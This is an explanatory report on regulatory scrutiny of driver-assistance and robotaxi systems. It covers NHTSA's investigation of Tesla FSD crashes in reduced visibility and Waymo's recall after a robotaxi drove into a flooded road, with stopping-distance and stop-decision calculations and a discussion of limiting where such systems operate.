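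NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the first phase of the agency's investigation, which began in October 2024 with four crashes and ended with nine. One of the nine killed a person and another injured someone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

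A warning just before impact is useless because a car needs room to stop. At speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and braking at $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 m to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver must get the warning at least 3.5 seconds before impact, and earlier if the driver has been looking elsewhere.

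Tesla began developing an update on June 28, 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is a weak defense, because it implies that the update would not have affected the other six, and even the three might still have happened. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is also concerned about the updated system and will examine six more recent incidents.

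NHTSA's questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) give an idea of what the agency suspects. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the detector produced, and whether efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility led to more misses. Finally, it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone proves little.

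Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. The manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* requires "a fully attentive driver" and warns that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade performance. Tesla has also told investors that direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Its public messages have been less cautious. NHTSA asks it to justify posts including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

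Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's case. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024), and no public version of a later response exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

The nine crashes also do not give a crash rate. That would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility, and a comparison with people driving in the same conditions. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. There may have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla described gaps in its data that could have led to under-reporting.

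An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but the agency gave the company until September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

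### Waymo's flood recall

A vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed down but then drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Nobody was hurt. According to recall documents quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems as affected.

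The documents do not explain why the software chose to continue, but the choice is harder than it looks. Wet roads are common and floods are rare, so a car that stopped for every sheet of water would block traffic and risk being hit from behind. If $p$ is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{flood}}}$$

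where $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of an unnecessary stop and $C_{\text{flood}}$ that of driving into a flood. If the flood is 100 times worse, the car should stop at any probability above 1%. If it is 10 times worse, because stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, the limit is 9%.

The rule only works if $p$ is well calibrated for low probabilities. If the network reports 0.5% when the true probability is 5%, the car will keep driving in the first case, even though it has detected the water. Floods are so rare in the data that probabilities this small are hard to check. For Tesla's system, the open question is mainly whether it detected the problem and warned the driver in time. Waymo's car detected the problem but had no driver to warn, so the outcome depended on the car's own response.

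### Restricting where and when a system operates

Waymo had no final fix when it filed the recall. As an interim remedy, it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps across its whole fleet by April 20, the day of the incident. The company told KTRK that it was adjusting its operations during intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it is permitted to operate. Restricting this domain is a useful fallback because the decision can use information from outside the car. A weather service can report heavy rain even if the car's network is confidently wrong, and a map can exclude a road that floods often. Some glare is also predictable from the sun's position at a given road and time. Fog banks and dust are harder to predict because they can be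 much smaller than the area a forecast covers.

Who applies the limits matters as much as what they are. Waymo sets them for its entire fleet, while Tesla leaves the choice to drivers using FSD. NHTSA noted in its first request to Tesla that drivers may not be aware of this. A driver who believes the car can handle a whiteout has little reason to take over before entering one. Tesla does set limits itself where no driver is responsible, such as the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin.

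A restriction can be partial, such as a lower speed limit. The stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can still stop within the distance it can see. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 5 m/s², a car that reliably detects obstacles at 50 m can drive at 72 km/h, and one that detects them at 20 m should slow to 43 km/h. The relevant distance is the one at which the *network* detects a dark car or a pedestrian, which may be much shorter than the visibility in a weather report. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Measuring these distances requires tests with real obstacles at known distances, because neither mIoU nor ECE measures detection distance.
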